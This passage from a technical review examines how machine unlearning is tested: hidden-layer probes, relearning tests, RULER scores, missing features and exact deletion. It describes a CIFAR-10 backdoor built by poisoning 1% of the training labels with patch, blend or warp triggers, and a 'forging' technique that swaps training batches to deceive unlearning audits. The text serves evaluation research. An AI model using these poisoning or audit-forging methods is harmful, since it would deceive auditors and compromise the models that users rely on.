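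The padded network has to be built deliberately, but a common shortcut has a similar effect. To forget a class, a developer can delete its output unit, so that the network never predicts it. Accuracy on that class falls to zero, and accuracy on the other classes can only stay the same or rise. The hidden layers don't change, so zero accuracy on the forgotten class is not evidence that anything was removed from them. Unlike the padded network, this one may give the remaining classes different probabilities than a retrained network would, and a finer output test could detect the difference.

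*Forgetting by Rewriting* also tests removal when the developer knows about only some of the altered data. In the experiment, an attacker relabelled 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and added a hidden trigger to them, so that an 18-layer network would give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appeared. The trigger was a small patch, a faint blended image or a slight warp. The developer knew about only 10% of the altered images. Retraining without those images left the attack working 76–100% of the time, because the network still learned the trigger from the other 90%. The right comparison here is therefore a network trained on clean data.

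A one-layer edit removed the directions in the network's last hidden layer that best separated the known altered images from clean ones.

| Attack success (%) | Patch | Blended image | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the edit, at the output | 1.5 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| New output layer on the features just before the edit | 94 | 100 | 73 |
| The same test on a clean network | 1.5 | 58 | 2.4 |
| One training step after the edit | 97 | 100 | 76 |

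The single training step used 120 clean images and eight with the trigger. A clean network given the same step stayed at a 1–2% attack success rate, so eight images were not enough to teach the attack from scratch. SalUn had an even lower attack success rate at the output than the edit, but training a new output layer on its features restored the attack to 79–100%.

The clean network had never seen the blended trigger, but it still scored 58% on that attack once it had a new output layer. The 100% probe result for the blended trigger is therefore much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the 94% for the patch.

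### Comparing hidden layers with retrained models

A perfectly forgotten class should not necessarily be impossible to find inside a network. A network retrained without cats has still learned about fur and ears from dogs, so its hidden layers may separate cats from other animals quite well. *Forgetting by Rewriting* therefore trains several networks without the forget set, applies the same probe to each and measures

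ProbeGap = |probe score of the altered network − average score of the retrained networks|

at every layer. A score far above the retrained networks' range suggests that the method has hidden the information. A score far below it means that the method has erased more than retraining would, which can itself reveal what the developer removed.

One experiment used 14 methods to make a small network forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost all of them lowered accuracy on threes to 0.6% or less, so output accuracy was no use for ranking them. Deleting the output unit left every probe score unchanged. A new output layer relearned the digit better after the gradient methods than on retrained networks, but worse after edits that remove directions from a layer. No approximate method scored within the range of the retrained networks on every probe. A small ProbeGap does not prove removal, because a different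 probe might detect information that this one missed.

*Relearning tests* train the altered model further to see how easily the removed material comes back. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, do this without any real images. They generate random vectors in the network's last hidden layer, label the ones its output layer classifies least confidently as the removed class, and retrain only the output layer. Networks that had never seen the removed class also recovered some ability to recognise it, so they score each method by how much more it recovers than a network retrained without that class. Bad Teacher had some of the largest excesses. In one example, its features for the removed class were still tightly clustered, so the output layer needed only a small change to recognise the class again.

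*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* adds up the model's error on the forget set during relearning, measured relative to the lowest error it can reach, and treats a higher total as better. In the three-point regression, the gradient-ascent weight of −10/7 starts further from the removed point than the retrained weight of 5/6, so it takes longer to relearn and scores better. This standard suits a developer who wants the material to stay out of the model, but not one who wants to match retraining.

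*RULER* compares the last hidden layers of the altered and retrained networks without retraining any part of the altered network. For each record, it measures the cosine similarity between the two networks' features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Its main score is the average similarity for removed records minus the median for retained ones. A negative score means that the altered network's features match the retrained network's less closely for removed records than for retained ones.

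The tests used small networks on ten datasets of tabular records. Bad Teacher passed the output tests, with membership attacks close to guessing on average, but scored −0.003 to −0.005 on the hidden-layer measure. This is stronger statistically than it is in size, and there are several reasons for caution:

- The tested version of Bad Teacher had only the untrained teacher and used true labels to preserve the retain set, so the result may not apply to the original two-teacher method.
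- The four other methods had similarly small scores. When *RULER* replaced the retained records' median with their mean, only 3 of 12 results remained statistically significant and 5 changed sign.
- With ordinary small-batch training, the sign reversed for three of those four methods.

The score in *RULER* compares networks that began from the same random weights, but random batches make their features drift apart for reasons unrelated to removal. Its results therefore suggest that output tests miss internal differences, but they don't reliably measure how large those differences are.

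A second score in *RULER* needs no retrained network. For each removed record, it finds the most similar retained record in the hidden layer and ranks that similarity against the same figure for retained records. The expected value is 0.5. In a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the score for people whose images were to be removed was 0.73–0.94 before unlearning, and none of the tested methods brought it back to 0.5. But on the tabular data, the scores of retrained networks also differed from 0.5, by about as much as those of unlearned networks. A score of 0.5 is therefore an unreliable target, as zero is for a probe.

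### What retraining would have learned instead

Hidden differences can matter as soon as someone trains the model again. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that one training step on the output layer can separate two models that gave identical outputs before it. Let Φ be a matrix with one row of last-layer features per example, with subscript R for the retrained model and U for the unlearned one. Then

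Σᵢ dᵢ² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖Φ_R Φ_Rᵀ − Φ_U Φ_Uᵀ‖².

Here dᵢ is the total difference between the two models' predictions after a step on example i, η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The right side is zero only if every pair of examples has the same dot product in both models.

In the padded regression, the padded network and a network with only the 5x/6 unit both predict 0.833 at x = 1 before any further training. After one step on the removed point (1, 4) with η = 0.1, the network with one unit predicts 1.053, while the padded network, whose old unit has become active again, predicts 1.577. But any extra unit would have sped up learning, whether or not it came from the removed data, so fast relearning is evidence of leftover influence only when similar retrained networks relearn more slowly.

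Dolgova and colleagues also prove that removal can require a model to learn something new. In their example, an obvious shortcut predicts the label for every record. A less obvious pattern predicts the label in the retain set but the opposite label in the forget set, and the two effects cancel. A network trained on all the data uses only the shortcut. Retraining without the forget set makes the second pattern useful, and the network relies on it almost entirely. This can happen however small the forget set is.

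Random labels do not produce this change, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. If the forget set is a fraction ε of the data, the shortcut ends up (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the new feature, or about 50 times as strong when ε is 1%. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. The example is deliberately simple, and real forget sets rarely cancel a pattern so neatly, but it shows that unlearning can require more than erasing.

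In a larger experiment, Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, taking one class from each group of similar classes. They kept the hidden layers fixed, trained a new output layer to identify flowers, and measured how many of the retrained network's features were missing, giving more weight to stronger features.

| Model | Missing features on flower images | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
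|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 90.3 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Influence function | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Gradient ascent with descent on the retain set | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5 |

Most of the methods had done well on standard unlearning tests. The table measures damage that those tests miss, since the random-label method lost almost 15 points on a task unrelated to the removed classes. It does not measure removal, because the original network ranks second even though nothing was removed from it, and the influence-function update barely changed that network. On images like those in the forget set, some methods left the network close to the original and others moved it far from the original, but none brought it close to a retrained network.

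Dolgova and colleagues then put missing features back into the SalUn network. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, but adding random features did not, so the missing features were probably a cause of the loss.

### When outputs are enough

People who can only query a model can learn only from its outputs. If those outputs match a retrained model's on every input, old features behind zero weights cannot affect anyone. *RULER* reports no exploitable risk for a classifier that reveals only its predictions. A strong output test may therefore be the most relevant one for a company that keeps its weights private and never trains the model again.

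The reply depends on the outputs matching for every input, but tests can check only some inputs. A model that matches on the removed photographs might still differ on cropped copies or on other pictures of the same person.

Evidence from a model's outputs also stops applying when someone gets access to more than those outputs. Publishing the weights allows anyone to probe the hidden layers. Some services return a model's *embeddings*, its hidden-layer features, for search, and *RULER* points out that these can help an attacker identify removed records. Further training can also expose differences that the outputs didn't show, whether a customer fine-tunes the model or the developer updates it. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, for example, quickly relearned Korean. Even the next deletion request can expose such differences, since most approximate methods start from the weights left by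 the previous removal.

### Why nearby weights are not proof either

Comparing the weights directly works for a linear model with a single minimum. In the three-point regression, for example, a model with a weight of exactly 5/6 is identical to the retrained model. The comparison does not work for deep networks, even though the weights determine the hidden layers as well as the outputs.

The distance between two models' weights can be misleadingly large. Hayes and colleagues point out that swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Two runs that both retrain without the removed data can also end with weights that are far apart. Nobody knows how small the distance would have to be to show that the data's influence is gone.

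A small distance does not prove removal either, because the same weights can come from different data, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call the deliberate use of this fact *forging*. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer could therefore leave the model unchanged, replace each batch in the training record that contains the removed example with another that gives almost the same step, and present the result as a run that never used the example.

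The training run used earlier to illustrate amnesiac unlearning gives an exact example. It visited (1, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 1) in that order and ended at a weight of 0.676. At the starting weight of 0, (1, 4) and (2, 2) both have a gradient of −4, so a first step on (2, 2) would have been the same. Training on (2, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1) therefore also ends at 0.676, without using the outlier (1, 4). However, a single pass over the two remaining points ends at 0.46.

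Thudi and colleagues found such replacement batches for standard networks and datasets, within a small error at each step. Auditors have to allow some error because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites later objections that exact forging is unrealistic under a fixed-point model of computer arithmetic, and that forging is difficult and can be detected in experiments. These objections affect how easily a company could cheat an audit, but closeness still fails as a definition of removal because the regression example does not depend on rounding.

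Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm, so a developer has to show which procedure produced the model and let someone check it. They say this invalidates all the approximate methods that existed at the time. That goes too far if it includes certified removal, whose guarantee is already about procedures, but the criticism applies to methods whose only evidence is that one altered model is close to one retrained model.

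### What exact deletion reveals

*Forgetting by Rewriting* takes the same approach and builds models whose computation makes removal provable. The features are fixed in advance. In the main version they come from 544 edge and colour filters that the designers wrote by hand, so no training image affects them. Penalised linear regression then finds the output weights,

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B,

where G sums φφᵀ over the training examples and B sums φyᵀ, with φ for an example's features and y for its label. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its terms from both sums and solves again. In the three-point regression, this means subtracting 1 from G = 6 and 4 from B = 9, which gives 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6.

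The model's discrete choices are harder to handle. The method selects λ on validation data and labels extra images with its own predictions, and a deletion might change any of these decisions. A decision can change only if the gap between the top two options is small compared with the change in the weights, so the developer rechecks only the close ones. For all 2,400 deletion requests tested on three datasets, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error.

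The guarantee involves a trade-off with accuracy. With hand-designed features, the model reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Features from a large pre-trained network raised this to 98%, but the proof no longer covers the images used to train that network.

Even exact deletion does not hide who asked for it. When U-LiRA had only the new model, it did no better than guessing, as it would against a retrained model. When it had both the old and new models, it ranked a removed record above one the model never used in 95% of comparisons for batches of 250 deletions, and in more than 99.9% for single deletions. The test used small models that overfitted their data, which makes attacks easier, but scores on other datasets and features were still 0.89–0.98.

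The leak occurs because, for squared error, the change in the weights is exactly the Newton step, so anyone who knows the remaining data's curvature can recover the removed example's gradient. In the three-point regression, the weight falls by 19/42, and multiplying by the curvature of 6 gives 19/7, which reveals the removed label as before.

Approximate methods leak in a similar way, but a better approximation could not fix this leak, because the new model is already the retrained one. Returning only labels instead of probabilities reduced the attack to nearly random guessing on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. Hiding a deletion from someone who has both versions of the model would require adding noise, with a guarantee that covers the two models together.
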